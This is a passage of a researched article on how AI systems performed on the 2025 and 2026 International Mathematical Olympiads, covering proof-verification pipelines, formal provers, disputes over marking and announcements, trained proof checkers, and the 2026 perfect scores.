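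1. The model writes a solution. The instructions put rigour above the final answer, and tell it to report a partial result if it can't find a full proof.
2. It reviews and improves its draft, with a new allowance of thinking tokens.
3. It receives the proof again with instructions to act as an examiner. It checks every step and lists the faults without correcting them.
4. It can then review the list and delete any complaints that are mistaken.
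5. It revises the proof using the list, and the procedure returns to step 3.
6. The procedure accepts a proof that passes the examination five times, and rejects one that still has serious faults after many revisions.

The examiner sorts faults into two kinds. A "critical error" breaks the argument. One example in the instructions is concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. This fails when A = 5, B = 4, C = 3 and D = 0, because 2 is not greater than 4. A "justification gap" is a step that may be true but needs a better argument. The examiner assumes such a step is true and checks the rest.

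Requiring five clean examinations makes it less likely that an error gets through. If one examination misses a particular error 20 percent of the time, and the examinations are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

0.2⁵ = 0.00032,

or about 1 in 3,000. The real protection is probably weaker, because the same model wrote the proof and may have the same blind spot each time. Huang and Yang say that their examiner seldom misses critical errors, but they did not measure how often it does. In March, o3-mini had been a hopelessly generous grader of USAMO proofs, and an examiner like that would make this procedure useless.

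With this procedure, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced solutions to problems 1 to 5. In the first version of the work, however, Huang and Yang told the model to use induction on problem 1 and coordinates on problem 2. They argued that such general hints only reduce the computing needed, and later obtained solutions to both problems without them, with more computing.

The hint for problem 1 was more helpful than it may sound. In that problem, a line is "sunny" unless it is parallel to the x-axis, the y-axis or the line x + y = 0. A set of n different lines, with n at least 3, passes through every point (a, b) where a and b are positive whole numbers and a + b is at most n + 1. Contestants had to find how many of the lines could be sunny.

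The points form a triangle with n points on each side, and 3n − 3 of them lie on its boundary. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two boundary points, so n such lines cover at most 2n of them. If n is 4 or more, 3n − 3 is greater than 2n, so one of the lines must run along a side. That line isn't sunny, and removing it leaves the same problem with n − 1 lines. Repeating this reduces the problem to n = 3, where a short check shows that 0, 1 or 3 lines can be sunny, but not 2. A solver told to use induction still has to count the boundary points, but already knows the plan of the proof.

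The solutions without hints are therefore the ones that matter. Huang and Yang published them in full but did not name an outside marker or say how many runs each problem needed. The result therefore shows what Gemini could do with enough attempts, but not how often it would succeed.

Better evidence came from a contest for university students held after Huang and Yang had released their code. When the MathArena team ran their procedure with Gemini on the new problems, the model's score rose from 57.7 to 94.5 percent, which would have placed it third instead of 92nd among 434 human participants. By October, Huang and Yang had also solved the same five IMO problems with Grok 4 and GPT-5, though GPT-5 might have seen the problems in training.

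These results suggest that much of the gap between 13 points and gold came from how people used the models. Forecasters who looked only at published scores could easily have missed this.

### Problem 6

None of these systems solved problem 6. Of the 630 contestants, six solved it completely and 569 scored zero on it, according to TBPN Digest.

The problem asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025 by 2,025 grid, without overlapping, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. One simple method leaves a diagonal uncovered and places a horizontal strip on each side of the gap in every row. The first and last rows need only one strip each, so the total is

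2 × 2025 − 2 = 4048.

In the attempt that Huang and Yang published, Gemini tried to prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. It assumed that each tile must lie entirely to the left of the uncovered squares or entirely to the right. A 4 by 4 grid shows why this is wrong. Letters mark the tiles and dots mark the uncovered squares:

```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

Tile C is to the left of the uncovered square in the second row and to the right of the one in the third. This arrangement uses five tiles, while the strip method needs six. On the full grid, the smallest possible number of tiles is 2,112, a little over half the minimum Gemini was trying to prove.

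### Aristotle and Seed-Prover

The two formal systems also failed on problem 6. For both systems, people translated the problems into formal statements by hand, and a language model suggested an answer when a problem asked for one.

Harmonic's Aristotle uses a language model with more than 200 billion parameters to search for proofs in Lean, one step at a time. Like AlphaProof, it concentrates on the hardest unproved part and retrains on its own attempts at a problem. Its main addition, described in *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025), is a way of planning in ordinary language. The system writes a prose proof and splits it into lemmas, smaller statements that lead to the result. It then translates the lemmas into Lean and tries to prove each one. If the main proof still fails, the system receives a list of the lemmas it has proved, keeps those and proposes new ones.

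This allowed Aristotle to recover from errors in prose drafts of proofs. On problem 4, about sequences of whole numbers, one draft contained the claim that a strictly decreasing sequence of positive integers eventually becomes constant. This confused strictly decreasing sequences, which never repeat a value, with sequences that can stay level. Aristotle kept the main idea and repaired the argument while translating it into Lean.

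Problem 3 shows how Aristotle handled a question that asks for an answer. It concerns functions f from positive whole numbers to positive whole numbers such that f(a) always divides

bᵃ − f(b)^f(a).

Contestants must find the smallest c for which f(n) is never more than cn. One such function equals 1 at every odd number, 16 at 4 and 2 at every other even number. Since f(4) = 16, c must be at least 4. Proving that 4 is always enough is harder. To do this, Aristotle defined the set of primes p for which f(p) is greater than 1, a useful idea that does not appear in the problem.

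Aristotle produced complete proofs of problems 1 to 5. Lean checked four of them, and a separate geometry program handled problem 2. Five complete solutions would earn 35 points, but no IMO coordinator marked them, and the paper's main text does not include the time taken.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover was slower than the prose models. Luoxin Chen, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Seed-Prover* that it writes a whole Lean proof at once, beginning with lemmas, and then revises it using Lean's error messages. On one problem from 2022, revision cut the number of proofs Seed-Prover needed from 8,192 to at most about 256, counting revised versions.

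On the hardest problems, Seed-Prover first generates about 5,000 guesses about the problem, such as "this function never takes the same value twice". It tries to prove or disprove each one, and the proved guesses become lemmas that suggest further guesses. After days of this, it uses a few hundred of the most promising lemmas to attempt the main proof. AlphaProof's proof of the 2024 problem 6 apparently used no general facts of this kind.

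ByteDance took part at the IMO's invitation and had to submit its proofs by July 18. By then, according to ByteDance Seed (2025), its geometry program had solved problem 2 in two seconds, and Seed-Prover had solved problem 5 within a day and problems 3 and 4 in three days each. Seed-Prover also had a correct construction for problem 1 but no full proof. The IMO certified a score of 2 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 7 + 0 = 30. Seed-Prover completed problem 1 after four more days of searching, so the *Seed-Prover* paper counts five solved problems in its summary. *Seed Prover 1.5* (ByteDance Seed, 2025), which introduced a more efficient successor in December, still described the July result as silver.

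The difficulty of the first two problems depended heavily on the method. Problem 1 has a short prose proof, but it uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious in a picture but awkward to state and prove in Lean. Aristotle avoided this step with an unusual algebraic proof, and Seed-Prover's proof ran to 4,000 lines. ByteDance's geometry program solved Problem 2 in two seconds, while the public language models in MathArena's test failed almost completely on it.

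The table lists the main results on the 2025 paper.

| System | Proof type | Time | Who or what checked it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | Prose | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former IMO medalists | 35 |
| Gemini Deep Think, advanced version | Prose | Within the 4.5-hour limit | IMO coordinators | 35 |
| Aristotle (Harmonic) | Lean, plus a geometry program | Not given | Lean and the geometry program | Five complete proofs, worth 35 |
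| Seed-Prover (ByteDance) | Lean, plus a geometry program | Three days | Lean and the geometry program; score certified by the IMO | 30 |
| Seed-Prover, extended search | Lean, plus a geometry program | Four more days for problem 1 | Lean and the geometry program | Five complete proofs, worth 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Huang and Yang's procedure | Prose | Not given | Gemini itself; no outside marker named | Five solutions, worth 35 if correct |
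| Gemini 2.5 Pro in MathArena's test | Prose | Not given | Two human judges | 13.3 on average |

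## The dispute over whether the 2025 results counted

Critics questioned whether the 35-point scores from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were valid, given who marked the proofs and how little the companies revealed about their methods. Critics also questioned whether even a valid score on the 2025 exam demonstrated a new AI ability.

### What the IMO certified

In 2025, for the first time, the IMO invited a selection of AI companies to a fringe event. They presented their work to students and privately tested closed models on the new problems. On the closing day, July 19, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the IMO "cannot validate the methods". It could not confirm how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results. He added that a correct proof is valid whether a student or an AI model produced it. Members of the Lean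 forum reproduced the statement in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a discussion started by Jiang (2025). When a reporter asked about OpenAI, the contest's Australian hosts referred the reporter to the same statement, according to The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025).

Two days later, Dolinar confirmed Google's 35 points. The IMO therefore vouched that Google's five proofs were correct, but not that the model had kept to the time limit and used no tools, or that it could repeat the result. The IMO did not vouch for OpenAI's proofs, and Joseph Myers, who was at the contest, did not think any of the 91 coordinators had marked them.

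Some accounts gave the IMO a larger role. Gary Marcus, a critic of hype about language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* (2025) that Google's model ran under the IMO's supervision. Luong and Lockhart, in their announcement, described the IMO's review as covering only the answers.

### No agreed rules

On June 28, Kevin Buzzard wrote in Jiang's thread that he was nervous about "possible chaos" in July. He had emailed the organisers much earlier to suggest an official Lean translation of the problems, but they had not replied. Without an official translation, each team could choose its own, and might privately try several until it found one its system could handle. A team writing its proofs in prose could generate 100 solutions, pick the best and mark it itself. Nobody knew which companies would enter, or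 which would say nothing if they did badly. As a member of the IMO Grand Challenge committee, Buzzard also worried that a lot of people's money might depend on his opinion.

Myers thought that in a fair test of prose proofs, the coordinators who had marked students' scripts on a problem would also mark the AI's solution. If the system made several attempts, it would have to select which one to submit without help, and it could not submit much more text than a person would. He thought companies wanting this kind of assessment should have approached the IMO well in advance.

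The IMO arranged for coordinators to mark Google's prose proofs, but it did not publish rules like these. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that there were no formal agreements on how AI systems could take part. Some people involved also thought it unfair that a company could hide a failure when the IMO publishes a student's score even if it is zero.

OpenAI's Noam Brown said the IMO had invited the company to a formal version of the contest about two months beforehand. According to his posts, quoted in Jiang's *openai claiming gold medal results* (2025), OpenAI declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and nobody approached it about a prose option. Google's prose proofs went to coordinators, so OpenAI might have been able to send them its proofs too if it had asked.

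If some companies failed and did not report it, the announced scores would be a poor guide to how well AI systems usually did on the 2025 problems. Those failures would not affect the narrower claim that at least one system solved five problems, because they have no bearing on whether that system's proofs are correct.

### OpenAI's markers

OpenAI hired its three markers from outside the company, Alexander Wei said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. Thang Luong, who led Google's project, objected that the markers had not followed the official marking guidelines, according to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*. The markers could hardly have followed them, because the IMO keeps its marking schemes confidential. Coordinators also compare decisions so that every contestant loses the same number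 of points for the same gap in a proof. Three medalists can agree unanimously and still mark more generously than the coordinators would have.

However, the official marking scheme matters most for incomplete solutions. A complete proof earns 7 points under any reasonable scheme, so the main question is whether OpenAI's five proofs have gaps, which anyone can check because the proofs are public. One commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* read both companies' solutions to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected them all to get full marks, although much of OpenAI's proof of problem 4 went in circles. Marcus and Davis accepted all five of OpenAI's answers as correct and did not think graders should deduct points for their odd style. But a member of the Lean forum could not understand the proofs and thought the score would depend on how charitable the grader was.

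OpenAI had no points to spare, because the gold cutoff was 35. Suppose that, for each proof, there was a 5 percent chance that official markers would have deducted at least one point, and that these chances were independent. The chance of keeping all 35 points would then be

0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent.

If each of the five proofs had a 2 percent chance of losing a point, the chance of a gold-level score would be about 90 percent. A reader can therefore be fairly confident in each proof and still have real doubts about the gold-level score. A score of 34 would have been almost as good evidence of mathematical ability, but most of the forecasts were about gold.

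Google's score is better supported than OpenAI's. Some coordinators were unhappy with how companies sought marks, and the coordinator quoted above was sceptical of any claim that coordinators had verified results. That coordinator said company representatives had walked around the closing party with laptops, asking for proofs to be marked on the spot. A grader gave a similar account in *IMO 2025*. Neither named the company or pointed to an error in Google's proofs, and Dolinar publicly confirmed Google's score. Even someone who rejects OpenAI's marking entirely has good reason to accept that one AI system scored 35.

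### How the conditions change a score

Terence Tao made a more general objection on Mastodon. He argued that an AI system's results can differ enormously depending on the resources and help it receives, so AI ability is not a single quantity. He imagined an IMO team leader who changes the exam to help the students, so that some who might not reach bronze under the normal rules could reliably reach gold.

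The table compares most of his examples with the companies' own accounts of what they did.

| Tao's change to the exam | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Students get days instead of hours | No | No |
| The leader rewrites the problems in an easier format | No | No |
| Students can use software, textbooks or the internet | No | No tools or internet, but the model had "access" to a collection of solutions |
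| All six students work together on each problem | Similar, since the system used several agents in parallel | Similar, since the model explored several solutions in parallel |
| The leader suggests promising approaches | None reported | General tips on IMO problems |
| The leader submits only the best of six solutions | Selection method not disclosed | Selection method not disclosed |

Tao also imagined the students getting a machine that speeds up time, so that they could fit months of work into the exam. A company can do something like this by running many computers at once. Asked about OpenAI's parallel computing in the Sequoia Capital interview, Brown said he probably couldn't go into much detail.

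Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University, made the same point about selection in Scientific American. AI models often write several solutions and choose the strongest, which she compared to students working separately and then submitting only the best answer. The effect can be very large. A student with a 50 percent chance on each of five problems has only a

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 percent

chance of solving all five. If six such students work independently and always recognise a correct solution, their chance of solving any one problem is

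1 − 0.5⁶ ≈ 98.4 percent,

and their chance of solving all five is about 92 percent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because students with similar training tend to fail on the same problems, and so do repeated attempts by one model.

This is a good reason not to say the systems were as good as a student who scored 35, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could solve the problems. Six students with no chance of solving a problem still have no chance when they work together, and somebody or something has to recognise which solution is right. Most of the forecasting questions also allowed unlimited computing power within the time limit.

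Human help would be a more serious problem. Wei told Sequoia Capital that he watched the model's partial progress during the exam and checked its proofs by hand before sending them to the markers. Nothing in his account suggests that he steered the model or chose among its proofs, but an outsider could not have verified that he did neither.

Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed before the contest. Marcus and Davis took this as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI. But Tao added that his remarks were not about any single result, and Google had not published its method in advance either.

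### The timing of the announcements

OpenAI made its announcement before the closing party and, according to the grader who wrote *IMO 2025*, within an hour of the students receiving their medals. At the party, Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel. With her permission, he reported in Jiang's thread that the Jury and coordinators generally considered it "rude and inappropriate" for AI developers to announce results so soon. The coordinators generally thought companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony. Myers said he was not speaking for the IMO or its board.

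OpenAI said it had permission to publish. According to Brown, the team spoke to a board member beforehand and waited until after the award ceremony, as the board member had asked. The companies working with the IMO seem to have had a different understanding. Mikhail Samin, who criticised OpenAI publicly, reported that those companies had agreed at a meeting on July 16 to wait until July 28.

Google published its results on July 21, after getting permission to publish early. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, said the company had respected the board's original request to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Luong gave a similar explanation in Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). According to Willison, a rumour that Google was only waiting for its publicity department was inaccurate.

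These accounts can all be true. OpenAI was not part of the group that agreed to wait, and the board member may not have mentioned the later date. There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke a promise, though it could easily have found out what the coordinators wanted by asking more people.

The grader blamed the early announcement for drawing press attention away from the students and for making other companies rush, including the one whose employees brought laptops to the dinner. Myers had warned in June that hurried announcements would come while many of the people best able to assess them were busy at the contest or travelling home.

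Whether OpenAI posted its proofs on July 19 or July 28 doesn't affect whether they are correct. The timing matters somewhat more for trust, because people are less willing to take a company's word about its exam conditions if they think it behaved inconsiderately. But a hurried announcement is very weak evidence that OpenAI misreported those conditions.

### Were the problems too easy?

Greg Burnham accepted the scores but argued in August that they revealed little about AI progress. He had raised this possibility before the contest in Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*.

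His main evidence was the difficulty of the 2025 problems on Evan Chen's MOHS scale. The descriptions in the table summarise Burnham's assessments for Epoch AI.

| Problem | Subject | Rating | What it required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | One insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | A fair amount of case-by-case work |
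| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof |

Only one other paper since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. AI systems could already solve problems at that level. In May, Google had announced that Deep Think solved a USAMO problem rated 30, and the public version of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 of the 2025 IMO paper in one of MathArena's tests. The only harder problem was so hard that failing to solve it ruled out only extremely rapid progress. Burnham concluded that AI's ability was somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", a very wide range.

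A comparison with 2024 shows how much the choice of problems matters. A system that could solve every problem rated 30 or lower, and none rated higher, would have scored 35 in 2025, enough for gold. In 2024, it would have solved only problems 1, 2 and 4, for 21 points, 8 below the gold cutoff. Real systems don't follow the ratings this neatly, as AlphaProof showed in 2024.

Problem 3 was Burnham's clearest example of a problem that gives way to the obvious approach. It concerns functions f for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive whole numbers a and b, and contestants have to show that f(n) is never more than 4n. Because the condition holds for every a and b, a solver can get a long way by substituting values:

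1. Setting b = a shows that f(a) divides aᵃ, because it already divides f(a)^f(a).
2. Trying prime numbers shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. This step takes some work. In the first case, f(n) is clearly at most 4n.
3. In the second case, suppose an odd prime r divides f(n). Setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1, so r divides it too. This is impossible because r divides rⁿ. Every value of f is therefore a power of 2.
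4. Setting a = n and b = 3 shows that f(n) divides 3ⁿ − 1. The largest power of 2 that divides 3ⁿ − 1 is at most 4 times the largest that divides n, so f(n) is at most 4n.

Both companies' models followed the same general path. Burnham had seen language models do this kind of work for some time.

Problem 1 was easier for people but arguably a more interesting test of AI, because no public model that MathArena tested solved it. A person can see that removing a line along one side of the triangle of points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, and Chen's solution covers this reduction in one sentence. Google's proof used paragraphs of algebra, and Burnham found OpenAI's proof logically similar to Google's.

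The algebra itself is not difficult. If the removed line is x = 1, subtracting 1 from the first coordinate of each remaining point turns the condition

a + b ≤ n + 1 into a + b ≤ n,

which is the original condition for n − 1 lines. Burnham suspected that language models need such calculations because they lack spatial intuition, and that the new models succeeded because they had more time to think.

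Other readers saw the proofs differently. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* thought OpenAI's solution to problem 1 was very human and probably the approach most contestants would take. The commenter found Google's solution less intuitive but neater, and slightly suspected that an equivalent problem had appeared in the model's training data. Another reader was not convinced that Google's proof was neater overall, but admired its main lemma, which rules out exactly two sunny lines without a messy separate argument. Because readers disagreed this much, the style of the proofs is weak evidence about how the models reason.

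### Reliability

Burnham did see one real accomplishment. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and all five of its proofs were free of logical gaps. He thought this could matter well beyond mathematics, because in many fields people can recognise good work but no program can check it.

This concession weakens his case more than he suggested. Solving a medium problem occasionally is very different from solving five problems in one exam. To have even a 50 percent chance of solving all five, a system needs about an 87 percent chance on each, since

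0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50.

The public Gemini 2.5 Pro was far less reliable than this in MathArena's test. The 2025 gold cutoff was also unusually demanding, because a contestant who lost one point on the first five problems had to make it up on problem 6. The exam therefore tested reliability on easy and medium problems quite well, but it was a poor measure of how hard a problem AI could solve.

Huang and Yang's success with the public Gemini supports Burnham, since it suggests that most of the mathematical ability already existed. But greater reliability is still an important advance, because people who want to use an AI's proof care a great deal about whether it is right the first time.

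### A general model or a specialised one?

The companies' researchers thought it mattered most that the successful systems were language models rather than specialised provers like AlphaProof. Luong told Axios that Google's model was "actually very close to the main Gemini model" that people could already use. OpenAI's three-person core team, which spent about two months on the final push, told Sequoia Capital that it had avoided Lean because far more problems can be approached with informal reasoning than can be formalised.

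In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei pointed to proofs that ran to five or ten pages without a mistake, at a time when many leading models could not write a fully coherent five-page report. He also valued that the model did not guess on problem 6, though his colleague Sheryl Hsu found it a little disappointing to get only "no answer" after OpenAI had put a lot of computing into the problem.

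The result surprised people at OpenAI too. When Wei joined the company, he thought gold in 2025 was very unlikely. About two months before the contest, Brown offered to bet a colleague that their model would succeed. The colleague said he would take the other side at two-to-one odds, implying that he put the chance of gold below one in three. He declined only because he didn't want to bet against his own company's team. These people could see unpublished results, so the score was more than a routine continuation of what insiders already knew.

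Marcus and Davis called the scores "awfully impressive" but were reluctant to draw wider conclusions. Neither company had explained why its system was so much better than earlier models, so outsiders had little reason to assume that the methods would work in other fields. Marcus and Davis also thought the strange style of OpenAI's proofs suggested that its system was not a standard language model, but this is not strong evidence, because OpenAI's researchers said they had not spent much effort on making the proofs readable.

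The two also found Google's proofs better. On problem 2, Google's model gave a traditional geometric argument, while OpenAI's turned the problem into algebra and worked through more than 300 lines of it. Either approach earns full marks if correct, but the geometric one is more useful to someone who wants to understand the result.

One exam was not enough to determine how general the models were. Google researchers Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced a set of olympiad-level benchmarks in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* because they considered existing tests either too easy or too focused on short answers.

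### From the olympiad to research

Many mathematicians doubted that olympiad scores were much evidence of research ability. Buzzard recalled arriving at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help" any of the mathematicians there. He considered it an open question whether AI would progress from school techniques to modern research. Marcus and Davis called a prediction of AI-based "world-class mathematicians" within a year "pure fantasy".

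Even Wei was cautious, estimating that a research breakthrough takes about 1,500 hours of work, compared with 1.5 hours for an olympiad problem. He thought the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, were "still very far away".

Little more than a year later, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematicians and AI models had worked on it together, and the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called it a milestone in the history of mathematics. This made the doubts about research outdated, but it does not refute Burnham's argument that the models might have new abilities that the 2025 exam problems gave them no chance to show.

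## August 2025 to 2026: open models and perfect scores

The systems that reached a gold-level score in July 2025 were all closed, and none of them solved problem 6. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model with a gold-level score on the same exam, and in July 2026 several systems solved all six problems on that year's exam.

### Training a model to mark proofs

DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 on November 27, 2025. *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (Willison, 2025) describes it as a 685-billion-parameter model with open weights, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek reported gold-level scores on the 2025 IMO and the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam. The model used extra computing power during these tests.

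DeepSeek's method addresses the problem Terence Tao described in June 2025, that nobody can hire enough people to grade billions of training proofs. DeepSeek first trained a checker, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives it a mark. The company then trained a proof writer by reinforcement learning, using the checker's mark as the reward. The proof writer also had to assess its own proofs, and it received a higher reward for reporting a fault than for calling a faulty proof correct.

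This only works if the checker is strict. Suppose a tenth of the writer's proofs of some hard problem are correct, and the checker accepts 90 percent of correct proofs and 10 percent of flawed ones. Of all the proofs, it accepts

0.1 × 0.9 = 9 percent that are correct and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 percent that are flawed,

so half the rewards go to bad proofs. If the checker accepted only 1 percent of flawed proofs, about 91 percent of the rewards would go to correct ones.

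A checker can also give a flawed proof the right mark while citing an error that isn't there. DeepSeek trained another model to judge whether the reported errors were real. As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so the researchers ran the checker many times on each difficult proof and used the combined verdicts to train a better checker.

DeepSeek's score on the 2025 IMO problems is weaker evidence than a score on new problems, because solutions had been online for four months when the model came out. The model also fails the IMO Grand Challenge's rule that a system must be public before the contest.

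### Forecasts for 2026

The start-up Axiom soon gave forecasters a reason to take a perfect score seriously. On December 6, 2025, its system AxiomProver attempted the Putnam exam, and an official proctor sent the problems after each session began. Axiom (2026) reported that AxiomProver solved all 12 problems with proofs in Lean, 8 of them before the exam ended.

Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* (2025) opened on November 12. A copy of the page from May 2026 shows a price of 61 percent, but its text also lists 71 and 75 percent, probably from different dates. All three figures look low, since two language models had reached gold in 2025, when the cutoff was unusually high. The price partly reflects doubts about whether the Grand Challenge or the AIMO Prize would recognise the result, which "Yes" required, as in the 2025 market. It is also poor evidence of what informed people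 believed, because traders had put only $4,776 into this market, compared with about $1.0 million in the 2025 one.

Evan Chen had been more cautious about full marks, though he gave no probability or date. Writing as vEnhance (2025) in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, he thought existing models still couldn't even find the best arrangement of tiles in the 2025 problem 6. A year later, several systems got full marks on a different exam.

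### NVIDIA's official entry

The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai, with exams on July 15 and 16. According to its report *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA entered officially and scored 30 points within the 4.5-hour limit, one point above the gold cutoff. IMO graders marked every proof it submitted.

The graders gave one point each for problems 3 and 6, so the system must have earned full marks on the other four:

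4 × 7 + 1 + 1 = 30.

Without those two points, it would have scored 28, one point short of gold, as DeepMind's systems did in 2024. The Grand Challenge's rules and Christiano's conditions both exclude partial credit, so this official gold-level score would not have qualified under either.

NVIDIA also used AI to mark the proofs. One checker guided the system's search, and a separate jury of models then marked the most promising proofs. Both gave about 32 points to the work finished by the time limit. The whole difference from the official score came from problems 3 and 6, where both gave credit for arguments that the human graders considered nearly worthless. NVIDIA's researchers concluded that the models probably shared a blind spot. In any test that relies on AI judges, a second judge adds little if it misses the same errors as the first.

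The entry came closer to meeting the old demand for openness than any gold-level system in 2025, but not all of it was public in time. Vals AI's *NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra evaluated across our benchmark suite* (2026) shows that NVIDIA's general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had open weights by June 4. For the contest, NVIDIA used several models together. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Labs-Ultra-Math-RL* describes one of them, a specialised version trained to solve hard problems and find mistakes in proofs. NVIDIA has released that version too, but its full report came out only in September, two months after the contest.

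### Perfect scores

RedNote, the Shanghai company behind the social app Xiaohongshu, and the technology company Huawei were the first to report 42 points. Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, gave RedNote sole credit on the evening of July 22, two days after the IMO ended. A news-agency story, NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*, names both companies as the first to announce and dates Huawei's statement to Wednesday, also July 22. RedNote itself claimed only that no language model had previously earned a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process".

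According to the same story, companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit their solutions within a time limit. RedNote said the rules banned any human intervention and that it sent its solutions to the IMO's organisers for grading. The story doesn't specify the time limit, but it was presumably the 4.5 hours that NVIDIA reported, if both companies entered on the same terms. It also doesn't identify who graded the proofs from Huawei's system, Celia, so RedNote's result is better supported than Huawei's.

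RedNote's and NVIDIA's accounts describe a much fairer test than the 2025 arrangements. A company can no longer choose its own markers and call the result official, though it can presumably still keep a failure quiet.

RedNote had promised to open-source its model, dots-note-3.0, and on August 14 it published weights under the name dots3-note Preview. *dots3-note-prev*, a page by RedNote's AI group, Dots studio, describes a model with 280 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active at a time. But DataNorth's *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (2026) points out that this isn't the system that scored 42. That system used a different branch of the model inside an internal program that repeatedly generated proofs and used tools to evaluate and improve them, and the download includes neither that branch nor the program.

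On July 24, Anthropic published a perfect score for a general model, Claude Opus 5, which it had tested itself outside the official event. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the test in more detail than the press accounts give for RedNote or Huawei. The model worked without tools or any surrounding program and wrote four separate solutions to each problem. Each attempt had a limit of 256,000 tokens, but Anthropic reported no time limit. When an attempt ran out of tokens, Anthropic repeated it with a lower setting for thinking effort, which was necessary for one solution.

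A panel of three AI models judged all 24 solutions correct. Human experts also marked one solution per problem, chosen in advance, and gave each 7 points. Their marks are more important evidence because NVIDIA's experience casts doubt on AI panels. The model's training data ended in May, so it could not have learned the solutions.

The 24 correct solutions are also good evidence of reliability. A model that succeeded on 80 percent of attempts would get all 24 right less than 1 percent of the time. The results don't rule out a weakness on a single problem, though, because a model with a 50 percent chance of solving it would still succeed on all four attempts about 6 percent of the time.

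### Gold for 12 cents?

Other people ran public models on the exam paper with less careful marking. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, reported on LinkedIn that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had all scored 42. *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), by the AI coding software company Cline, gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of only 35. Differences in instructions, number of attempts or marking could explain the gap.

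Cline gave each problem to eight models and told them to submit their best complete solution. Two AI graders marked the proofs without being shown which model wrote them, and a third settled disagreements. Cline ran several attempts and counted each model's best score on each problem, which favors models with inconsistent results.

The table compares some of these scores with the other results and human scores. The US figures are averages from the International Mathematical Olympiad's *Team Score Distribution* (2026), and the medians are Cline's. The medians for individual problems need not sum to the median total.

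| Solver | Who marked it | Total | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedNote's system | IMO organisers, according to RedNote | 42 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Huawei's Celia | Not given | 42 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | AI panel and human experts | 42 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AI graders (Cline) | 42 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | AI graders (Cline) | 41 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
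| Kimi K3 | AI graders (Cline) | 35 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| NVIDIA's system | IMO graders | 30 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | AI graders (Cline) | 30 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| GLM 5.2 | AI graders (Cline) | 21 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| US team, average | IMO coordinators | 34.5 | 7.0 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Median contestant | IMO coordinators | 16 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

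Cline's headline is about DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model that had no special olympiad training, according to Cline. Its best run cost 12 cents, compared with $17.20 for Claude Fable 5. But it completely solved only three problems, and 9 of its 30 points were partial credit from AI graders. If human graders had given one point each for problems 3 and 6, as they did for NVIDIA's system, the total would have been

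7 + 4 + 1 + 7 + 7 + 1 = 27,

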